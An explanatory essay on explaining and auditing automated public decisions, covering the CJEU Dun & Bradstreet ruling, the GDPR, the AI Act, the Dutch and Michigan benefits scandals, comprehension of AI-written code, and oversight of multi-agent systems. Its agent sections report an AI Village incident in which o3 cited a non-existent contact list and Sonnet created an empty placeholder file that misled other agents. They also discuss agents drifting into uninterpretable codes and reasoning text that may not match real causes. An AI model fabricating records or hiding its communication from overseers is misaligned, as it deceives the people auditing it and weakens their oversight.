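In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, rated her as too poor a risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The agency went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect and had already told her enough.

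The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it had sent her a score. An Austrian federal court ruled in October 2019 that this was not an adequate explanation. The ruling became final, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had done its duty, although the agency had told her nothing more. CK then went to a court in Vienna, which saw clear signs that the agency's information was wrong. The score she had received indicated very good credit, but the assessment that lost her the contract indicated the opposite.

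The Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. The court asked the CJEU how much of this the law required the agency to disclose.

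The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had "actually applied" to her data to reach its result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. Organisations with complicated systems are not exempt. The court based the right to an explanation on the right to contest an automated decision, which people can't exercise effectively without knowing the reasons for the decision.

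It also suggested that an organisation might satisfy the duty by telling people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. This is more useful than a formula. Suppose version 4 of the housing office's risk model adds 25 points for a recent move. The office could tell the tenant that without the move she would have scored 46, and nobody would have asked for her payslips. It should add that if the payslips had arrived three days earlier, the engine would have assessed her income. She could not work out either fact from the formula, and only the second gives her something to contest.

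In the EU, a company can no longer decide for itself to withhold an explanation because of a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal a secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that no member state may decide the balance in advance like this. In the Houston case, the judge let the formula stay secret and left the school district free to stop using it. Under the European approach, a regulator or court can examine the calculation if the company still has it.

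The ruling's hardest requirement for an institution is to explain what was "actually applied". A description of how the model is supposed to work is not enough if a different version ran. The CJEU said that if the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it sent her, it had to explain the difference. The housing office would be in the same position if it explained the tenant's score from a manual written for version 3 when another version had produced the score.

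The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. The rules engine refused the tenant without an officer's involvement, so the refusal seems to qualify. Her score is harder to classify because an officer looked at it before asking for payslips. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the CJEU treated a credit score as a decision in itself where another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. An officer who asks for payslips whenever the score reaches 60 does draw strongly on it, but a request for evidence is a smaller step than a refusal. The office should mention the score whether or not the right covers it, since an explanation without it would mislead her.

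The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the GDPR changes were still under negotiation in July 2026, when separate changes to the EU's AI Act became law.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Most of the relevant duties concern high-risk systems, including those that assess people for public benefits or credit. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system that profiles people in these areas always counts as high-risk. The housing office's fraud-risk model would therefore be covered, but its rules engine probably would not, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software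 that only follows rules written by people.

| Duty | Article | Who has it | Start date for benefit and credit systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and keep it up to date | 11 | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Build the system so that it can log events automatically | 12 | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep the documentation until ten years after the system goes on the market | 18 | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
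| Keep the logs for at least six months | 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer, for logs they control | 2 December 2027 |
| Tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them | 26(11) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to a person who asks | 86 | Deployer | 2 August 2026 on paper |

For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties in the first four rows start on 2 August 2028, and the last two rows do not apply. These dates come from the July 2026 amendments, which are published in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on certain conditions, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

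The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use on the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. If the housing office keeps its present model, the tenant may have to wait until then for any of these protections.

The start date of Article 86 is uncertain. The amendments postponed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date is unchanged for provisions without their own date. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not start until December 2027, so Article 86 may have no effect before then. The exemption for existing systems also supports this reading. A tenant who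 relied on Article 86 today could argue from its literal text but would probably lose, so the GDPR is the safer basis for her request.

Once Article 86 takes effect, it will be broader than the GDPR right in one respect, because it covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher, for breaches that include failing to keep logs but not failing to explain a decision. Each member state has to set its own penalty for failing to explain.

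The logging duty gives the tenant limited help because its purposes don't include explaining a particular decision. Article 12 requires logs that are relevant to finding risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring a system after its sale, and to the deployer's own monitoring. The Act sets minimum contents for logs only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. A supplier could therefore comply with Article 12 and still produce logs as unreadable as the five lines in the tenant's file.

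### A challenge after 14 months

Suppose all these duties already apply, and the office and its suppliers keep only what the Act and their contracts require. The office refuses the tenant on 12 March, and she challenges the refusal in May of the following year.

| What a court would want to know | Minimum period for keeping it | What remains after 14 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the risk model works in general | Ten years from when the model went on the market | The supplier's technical documentation |
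| That she scored 71, and under which version | Six months, if the log recorded it | Nothing since August |
| That her payslips arrived on 11 March | 90 days, under the mailroom contract | Nothing since June |
| That rule R14 refused her | None in the AI Act | Whatever the office chose to keep |
| What the office told her | None in the AI Act | The tenant's own copy of the letter |

The court can learn how the model treats people who have recently moved, but has no way to confirm that the model ever scored this tenant. The best surviving evidence about her case is a letter that gives the wrong reason for the decision.

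The six months are a minimum. The Act also says that the period must suit the system's purpose, and an office that accepts challenges after 14 months can hardly argue that six months is suitable. Other laws may require a longer period, while data protection law may require the office to delete personal data sooner. The office can reconcile these requirements by keeping few records for long enough. The tenant's case needs only her score, the version, the threshold, the date the payslips arrived and the rule that led to the refusal. The office should keep these until the last day on which she can challenge the refusal, and stop the deletion if she does. Disputes can take years. CK won her case in October 2019, and the CJEU was still clarifying what the ruling entitled her to more than five years later.

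Even the ten-year period can end before someone challenges a decision, because it runs from the date the system went on the market and not from the decision. If the supplier launched a model in January 2028 and the office used it to refuse a tenant in March 2037, the supplier could discard the documentation in January 2038, four months before the tenant brought a challenge in May. The result would differ only if a later version counted as a new system. Article 18 also requires the supplier to keep the documentation available to national authorities, but gives the tenant and the office no right to it.

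### Britain and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make significant decisions without human involvement in more circumstances than before. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. These safeguards apply when no human was meaningfully involved in the decision, and they may still apply if an officer pressed "approve" after four seconds. The CJEU's ruling in CK's case does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

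The US has no general right of this kind, but it has an older and more precise rule for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, whether a person or a model made the decision. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. The official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see why a factor such as "age of automobile" matters.

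Under the same commentary, a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the housing office followed this rule, it could truthfully tell the tenant that her score reflected her length of residence, but she would learn nothing about the threshold or the late payslips.

The American rule has two advantages over the European ones. The lender has to contact the applicant first, so she learns at least that she can ask for the reasons. Regulation B also requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and any written statement of reasons for 25 months after they notify her. If she challenged a refusal after 14 months, the lender would still have to hold that evidence. The regulation does not require the lender to keep the old model, so she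 might still be unable to reproduce her score.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

In the Netherlands, the tax administration wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayment of childcare benefits, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A risk model selected some families for checks, but the policy that ruined them was separate from the model, even though people often tell this as the story of an algorithm.

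The Dutch Data Protection Authority described the model in a July 2020 report. It learned from earlier cases and gave applications a risk score. Officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority found that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

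According to *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 Amnesty International report, the official who checked an application received no information about why the model had given it a high score. Such an official knows that something is supposed to be wrong with the file but not what, so she can't tell when the model has made a mistake. The housing officer is better off, having at least a rough idea of what the score measures.

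A parliamentary committee examined the wider policy in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), published in December 2020. The tax administration applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. If a parent received €9,000 in a year, had to contribute €1,000 of her own, and could prove only €800 of it, the administration reclaimed the whole €9,000 rather than a part in proportion to the shortfall. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Fraud investigators also treated the customers of whole childcare agencies as suspects, so those families were investigated because of suspicion about their agency, not because of a score.

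Even a perfect explanation of the risk model would not have shown the second group of families why officials had picked them. The first group would have learned why someone opened their files, but not why a missing €200 cost them €9,000. They needed an explanation of the policy, which people had chosen and judges had approved.

The investigations also show that access to information depended on who asked for it. The regulator could demand documents, and it was able to establish that nationality was one of the model's indicators. Many parents who asked for their own files received pages of blacked-out text. The regulator's finding doesn't establish which families the model would not have flagged if they had been Dutch. To find that out, someone would have to run the version used at the time on each family's old data, with only the nationality changed.

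### Do people get useful answers?

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people are looking for. Most people lack the time and expertise to use it, and those who do may receive an explanation that sounds reasonable but doesn't help them. CK's experience supports this. She received a reasonable-sounding phrase about equal weighting, and would never have learned that her score might be wrong if she hadn't gone back to court.

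*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), draft British guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, said that an organisation that buys an opaque system off the shelf may need a second model to explain the system's decisions. The second model can only approximate the first, so it may give a plausible reason that the first never used. After the CJEU's ruling, an organisation that relies on a second model should check that its explanations match the procedure that ran.

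There are few good figures on how often people use these rights, and little evidence about what they receive. In a 2022 study, Jacob Dexe, Ulrik Franke and colleagues had volunteers ask 26 insurers in five European countries how they set premiums, and found shortcomings and omissions in the replies. An insurer answering a customer's question about a price may behave differently from a benefits office that has just refused someone, so the result doesn't apply directly to such refusals.

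The best reply to the critics is that these rights force institutions to keep their knowledge of their systems even if few people ask, because someone might question any given refusal. This works only if someone notices a bad answer. An office that no longer understands its system can still send every tenant the same paragraph about income, and most tenants cannot check it. Murphy makes the related point that regulation relies on a self-knowledge that many organisations using AI lack.

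A right to an explanation preserves knowledge only if organisations must also keep the evidence for at least as long as people can complain. Regulation B comes closer to this than the AI Act does. The ICO and Turing draft adds a simple step, which is to record each explanation the organisation gives, with a reference number and the time. An auditor could then compare what the organisation told people with what its systems did.

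She could also see patterns across cases that no single tenant can see. A hundred recent movers might each receive an accurate explanation of their own score, and none of them would learn that the office had begun to question far more people like them in January. In the Dutch case, it took a regulator with access to the model to establish that nationality was a factor. An individual right to an explanation does not reveal such patterns, so someone who can examine many cases at once has to look for them.

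## Do people understand systems that AI writes or runs?

Anyone who looks for such patterns also has to understand the software behind them, and AI now writes a growing share of it. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into the shared version of a program) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and a company that sells a coding model probably uses it far more than a city benefits office would. The figure also doesn't measure whether anyone understands the code.

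AI can write a program that applies the same rules to every claim until someone changes it, or AI agents can handle the claims themselves. Researchers have run several experiments on how well people understand AI-written code. The evidence about agents that run a whole process is mainly analysis and individual cases.

### An experiment with planted errors

If Naur was right that programmers build their theory of a program by working it out themselves, people who let a tool write the code should understand it less well. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* with 35 students, academics and professional developers.

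Each participant was given three small programming tasks in Java: removing the line break at the end of a text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. They solved one task alone and another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. Both programs had to pass the researchers' checks before the participant could move on. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They did not tell participants about the comprehension test in advance, so that nobody would study the code more closely than usual.

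The researchers then planted four errors in each program, for example by turning a plus into a minus or shifting a limit by one, and asked the participant to find them. In the third task, the participant searched for five errors in a solution they had never seen.

| | Self-written code | Code written with AI | Unseen code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
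| Share of participants' markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Share of found errors that participants put down to remembering the code | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

People worked through their own code 20% faster than code they had written with AI, and found 11% more of the errors (a difference of 8.5 percentage points). In a statistical model that combined speed and accuracy and adjusted for the task and the participant's skills, the estimated time per error was about 33 seconds for self-written code, 42 for AI-assisted code and 87 for unseen code. The first two estimates differ by 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 38%. The experiment is reasonable evidence of a difference, but the size of that difference is very uncertain.

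Participants finished the AI-assisted program in about 14½ minutes, compared with nearly 25 for the one they wrote themselves, and later spent only 30 seconds longer searching it for errors. But they missed 20% of the errors in it, compared with 11.5% in their own code, and saving ten minutes doesn't make up for an error that nobody notices. In the housing office's rules engine, for example, a deadline set one day too early could cause every tenant whose papers arrive on the last permitted day to be refused.

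Participants were only partly aware of the difference. Of the 33 who rated their understanding of both programs, 18 gave the two the same rating, 12 rated their own code higher and three rated the AI-assisted code higher. The ratings were still informative, since each extra point on the five-point scale went with about 20% less time per error. But one participant said that code written by people was easier to follow and cited the unseen solution as an example, although an AI had written that too. Ten admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially. One of them stopped as soon as the tests passed and called this "a problem for my future self", though in an institution such problems often fall to someone else.

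How people used the chatbot also seemed to affect how long they took to find errors. Oertel and colleagues measured reliance by the share of a participant's final code that came from the AI's replies, and lack of engagement by how much of the task description the participant had pasted into the chat. People who scored high on both took much longer to find each error, as did those who rated themselves more proficient with AI tools. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and people may have pasted more because they already found the task hard, so the result needs further research before organisations base policy on it.

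The test also does not separate understanding from memory. Someone who remembers typing a plus sign will notice a minus sign without knowing why the plus was right. What Naur called the theory of a program includes that reason, but no one asked the participants to give it.

### Do other experiments agree?

Four other experiments from 2026, which Oertel and colleagues summarise, point broadly the same way, with one apparent exception.

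In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Those who had AI assistance scored lower on a later comprehension quiz, especially if they had delegated the writing of code. In *(Im)paired Programming*, Balepur and colleagues compared 54 students who built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. Those who used the agent were substantially worse at recalling their code and saying what it was for. This result matters most for institutions, because agents leave people less of the work to do, and because the housing office has the same problem of no longer knowing what its 30-day rule is for.

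In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao and colleagues gave 15 people work on an existing program. An AI assistant improved their performance but not their understanding of the program. Their understanding didn't decline, at least on a single task, but if a team uses the time it saves to change twice as much code, it has twice as much to understand. Participants who frequently checked the assistant's output understood the program better, although this may be because better programmers checked more.

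The exception is *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* by Alakmeh and colleagues, who found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI. They had 21 participants, too few to rule out a moderate effect, so their result doesn't contradict the planted-errors experiment. With 21 people instead of 35 and the same average difference, that experiment's confidence interval would have been about 1.3 times as wide, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of people. The interval would have run from 42% less time per error in self-written code to 6% more, so the result would not have been statistically significant. Alakmeh and colleagues also found that participants who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it, and struggled when they had to apply what they had learned elsewhere.

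Older research suggests the loss isn't inevitable. Grinschgl and colleagues ran three experiments outside programming, with 172 people in each. People who passed mental work to a tool did the immediate task better but did worse on a surprise memory test. When they knew the test was coming, this memory disadvantage almost disappeared, even if they had to use the tool. Perhaps people fail to learn what a tool does for them mainly because they don't expect to need it.

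### From one session to ten years

Nobody has followed an institution, such as a benefits office, for years while AI changed its systems, and none of these experiments resembles that situation. In the planted-errors study, participants looked for errors in the same session in which they had written the code, and each task needed only one method, a short block of code that does one job. The study's AI tool was a fairly small model that ran on the researchers' own computers. A stronger model might leave people with less understanding, because they would step in less often, or with more, because its code would be closer to what they expected.

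Institutions may learn more from the results for unseen code than from the comparison between self-written and AI-assisted code. Once the original programmers have left, everyone in the housing office is reading code they have never seen, whether a person or an AI wrote it. In the experiment, people who had prompted for the code, checked it and corrected it needed less than half as long per error as people who had never seen it. This gap was much larger than the one between the AI-assisted group and people who had written every line themselves. If larger systems follow the same pattern, which nobody has tested, the office loses more when nobody works closely on a program than when someone does so with AI.

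AI could still reduce the number of people who have worked closely on a system. In the earlier invented example, four people each know the whole system, and the chance that all four have left after five years is about 10%. If AI lets one engineer do the work of four, and the office keeps only her, the chance that nobody is left rises to 56%. The staffing decision causes this increase, which would occur even if she understood AI-written code perfectly.

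### When agents handle the claims

The office can test an AI-written rules engine on old claims, set out its rules in a decision table and expect the next claim to follow them, however little anyone understands the engine. Agents lack that stability. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model in a loop. The software plans how to make progress, takes an action, observes the result, and repeats until the task is done. The steps can therefore differ from one case to the next.

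The housing office could replace its separate programs with four agents, which read applications, gather evidence, decide claims and write letters. If the tenant's payslips are missing on day 30, the evidence agent might search the mailroom's scans, write to her employer or do nothing. It might do something else for a neighbour with the same papers.

If the agent can take any of five actions at each of eight steps, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 possible routes through a claim. An office that handles 10,000 claims a year would never see most of those routes. Process mining could still produce a graph of the routes that past claims took, and a few routes would probably cover most claims. But the graph would only describe past claims, because the agent could take different routes in future.

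People who have to approve a general-purpose agent cannot rely on conventional risk assessment, according to Reid and colleagues, because it requires a complete list of the agent's activities in advance and nobody can write one. Many organisations therefore never move their agents beyond the trial stage. The usual solution is to restrict the agent's actions until such a list is possible. Reid and colleagues also consider approving each plan instead of the agent, or letting an agent build a track record as an apprentice does, though nobody can hold software accountable as they could an apprentice.

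The office can at least list the records each agent may open, the actions that need an officer's approval, and the decisions no agent may make. A court could learn from this list that an agent could not have refused the tenant without an officer, but not why the agent never looked for her payslips. The office would need a record of her case to explain that.

### Reconstructing what the agents did

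Agents can leave better evidence than people do in one respect. When the officer asked for payslips, the log recorded only her user number and the code for the document. An agent's log can include its intermediate reasoning, the text a language model generates before it acts. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that this text may not reflect what actually determined the action, but they still consider it one of the best available tools for understanding an agent's decision.

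With several agents, the evidence is also scattered. One may hold the application, another the search for payslips and a third the refusal, and no single log contains the whole chain. The framework identifies three reasons why an investigator may fail to establish which agent caused an outcome:

- The record has gaps. For example, nobody logged the message in which the evidence agent reported the payslips missing.
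- The record is complete, but the investigator can't tell which of hundreds of steps was decisive.
- No step was decisive, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

Better records can help with gaps and hidden steps, but they can't identify a single cause when a combination of decisions produced the outcome, as in the tenant's original refusal. Agents make such combinations more likely because more decisions interact, and the interactions can differ in each case.

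The quality of the messages between agents also matters. If the evidence agent writes "Proof of income is outstanding", the deciding agent can't tell whether the tenant sent nothing or nobody has checked the post. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which every message has fixed fields. For example, a form could record when the payslips were requested, when they arrived and when the scans were last searched. If the last field was empty, software could stop the claim until an agent or an officer had searched, and a later reader would see what had been missing. Reid and colleagues also recommend logging both the message each agent received and what it inferred from it. An investigator could then find where an agent took "outstanding" to mean "never sent".

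Agents can also put false information in the record. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 referred in mid-2025 to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. An auditor who found only the file could have made the same mistake. A record therefore has to show who or what created each document, and from what evidence.

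### A complete record that nobody can follow

An agent's work is auditable if an authorised person can reconstruct and verify what the agent did. It is legible if the people who run the agent or are affected by it can understand how it came to do that. This kind of legibility concerns the agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate steps. Institutional legibility also covers authority, evidence and whether a stranger can still read the record years later.

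Records of an agent's work can be complete without being understandable, and vice versa. Suppose the evidence agent made 400 searches and database queries before the tenant's refusal, and the office logged each one with its time and result. An auditor could replay the whole case and still not understand why the agent never opened the scanner's batch for 11 March. If the office instead kept only a clear half-page summary of the agent's plan, the auditor would understand it at once but couldn't check whether the agent had followed the plan.

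More logging improves the first property but can harm the second, because someone has to read the logs. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a case in August 2026 that involved about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at a minute each would take one person nearly seven months of full-time work.

Reviewers who can't keep up tend to approve whatever they are shown, which Reid and colleagues call oversight saturation. They come to trust the automated output too much, tire of repeated requests for approval, and may eventually lose the skill to judge the output. This can continue for a long time before a failure reveals it. An office could therefore have a person approve every refusal without anyone understanding the decisions.

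Organisations can use a second AI model to check the work of the first, but the second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The framework cites Kim and colleagues, who compared over 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the deciding agent and the checking agent both misread "outstanding", an officer will see that they agree and may not check further.

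Officers with little time would do better to read the agent's plan first. Barrak studied a chain of agents that planned, carried out and criticised a task, and found that a flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure. Later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

The framework also suggests a direct test of whether a record is legible. The office picks some completed cases and asks reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, what evidence the agents used and where a person could have intervened. It then measures the reviewers' accuracy, speed and confidence, and notes which handoffs they miss. Confidence needs measuring separately because it is a poor guide to individual performance. More than half the programmers in the planted-errors study thought they understood both programs equally well.

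### Legibility collapse

The logs in these examples are at least in ordinary language. Reid and colleagues use the term "legibility collapse" for what happens when agents that work together gradually shift from ordinary language to formats that people can't interpret without special tools.

This can happen without any attempt to hide something. Suppose the evidence agent first writes, "Payslips requested, none found, post delayed in this area, wait five days." A shorter version takes less computation to process and works just as well for the agents, so after some months the message might be "PS0 PD W5", and later a code that combines several such conditions. Human offices also develop shorthand, such as the housing office's "document 7" for payslips, but the officers use it every day and can explain it to a newcomer. If only agents use a code, there may be no person who can explain it.

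The framework describes legibility collapse as a risk in open environments, where agents from many organisations interact and no single party sets the rules. It presents this part of its analysis as exploring what could happen, not as a forecast. The risk is smaller inside one organisation, which controls all the agents and can require them to use fixed fields in plain language. Even then, a readable justification in a field may not match the agent's actual reasoning.

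A related problem starts in training, before an organisation deploys any agents. Today's models reason in human language largely because developers trained them on human writing, and further training for performance can make them less likely to do so. Reid and colleagues cite Anthropic's published document on its Fable 5 model, which discusses the model's tendency to produce illegible reasoning after such training. The housing office can't correct this itself, so it can only choose a different model or avoid relying on the reasoning text as its record of why a claim failed.

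The office has more control over which tasks it gives to agents. The framework advises organisations to consider a fixed workflow before using an autonomous agent, and a fixed workflow is enough for the 30-day rule. An agent could search for missing payslips, where flexibility helps, while a short program applies the deadline equally to everyone. If tenants start using their own AI agents to deal with the office, the office can require those agents to fill in the same form as everyone else, so that an officer can read what they sent.

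## How can staff keep their understanding, and how is it tested?

An officer who can read an AI agent's form still has to know enough about claims to notice when the form is wrong. Officers used to learn this by handling claims, which is the work the office has automated.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and on flight decks. Engineers who consider human operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. The rest is usually watching the system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes operators worse at both.

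Skills fade when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has only watched the system for years may no longer be able to run it well. People also recall easily only what they use often, and they develop the knowledge to handle unusual situations only through use and feedback. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Yet operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running does.

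Even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers may make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The computer also weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, so the operator can't check that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

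The argument about knowledge applies to a housing officer, because the rules engine now decides the ordinary claims and she gets no feedback on how she would have decided them. The argument about physical skill hardly applies, since she never has to take over the controls within seconds.

Bainbridge recommended letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that wasn't possible. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Her "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. A manager who sees few failures will be tempted to spend less on it.

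### Doctors who had become used to AI

Recent evidence on the loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the doctors still did some examinations without the software, depending on the date. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the software arrived.

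Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, working without the software, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

These doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience, so a real loss of skill within about three months would be alarming. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, although the association remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, adds seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

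A prospective trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before the AI period and 30.0% after it. Among the six experienced doctors, the share fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, and the margin of error includes a fall of about five points, slightly less than the Polish estimate. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that learning with AI improved trainees' later work, but they assessed only six doctors.

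The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using the software. Their measure would also miss a decline limited to the smallest growths.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the Polish study in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggested that doctors may simply move their attention to other parts of the examination, which they thought unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the software is absent or wrong. They recommended regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers said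 they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

These studies are only indirect evidence about a benefits office. Spotting a growth on a screen is a perceptual skill, and a doctor who misses more growths has not forgotten what they are or how the clinic works. But the studies give the office a reason to measure what its officers can do without the risk score, because it can't learn this from the results they produce with the score.

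### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud by people claiming benefits. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* reports that MiDAS made fraud findings without any human oversight, and that the people accused said they had almost no way to fight back. Automation had removed the investigator's task of examining a suspicious claim and judging whether the person had committed fraud.

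MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. In a first review, the agency and the US Department of Labor examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Accounts of the case often cite this result as showing that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time, but the rate doesn't carry over to the cases outside that review. The agency then turned to about 28,000 more cases, and its announcement *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year.

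The completed review covered 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a penalty and the person had not appealed. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, from the Michigan business association SBAM, separates the cases MiDAS settled alone from those that also went to an investigator.

| Who made the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
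| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The investigators probably prevented some false accusations, but the table can't show how many, because the agency may have sent them the stronger cases. It is still troubling that the agency had to reverse 44% of the findings in which a person took part. An investigator who starts from an automated accusation may do little more than confirm it.

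These figures measure whether the findings were right, and staff might have been able to explain even a wrong finding. Reviewers could evidently tell correct findings from wrong ones when asked to check, although they had federal help with the first batch. If so, at least some of the necessary knowledge still existed, but the process did not use it.

Staff had less control over the software. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that it was replacing MiDAS because it could not change its systems and processes quickly and efficiently. Old technology could cause that as easily as lost knowledge. A new system won't be enough on its own. Bridge Michigan reports that state auditors called for "improved human intervention" and warned that similar deficiencies would continue in any system without sufficient internal controls.

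### What teams do to keep their knowledge

Much of the current advice comes from programmers. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources published between February 2025 and September 2026, most of them articles by practitioners. Storey co-wrote the review, which excluded posts that only restated her argument. Like Naur, the practitioners describe a loss of understanding that stays hidden until someone has to change or explain the code. The review doesn't estimate how common this is, because people who write about AI may be unusually keen on it or hostile to it.

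They also raise the possibility of a vicious circle, in which people who no longer understand their system rely on AI for decisions they can't evaluate, and so understand even less. They say nobody has studied this systematically.

Several of the practices would suit the housing office, including the walkthrough, in which someone follows a case through the system and explains each step aloud. The office should choose a person who did not build the system, because a builder can fill a gap in the records from memory without noticing. The engineer can sit in and correct mistakes at the end.

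Rotating staff through different parts of the work keeps the office from depending on one officer who remembers the old model. But if staff rotate too often, nobody stays long enough to learn the difficult cases.

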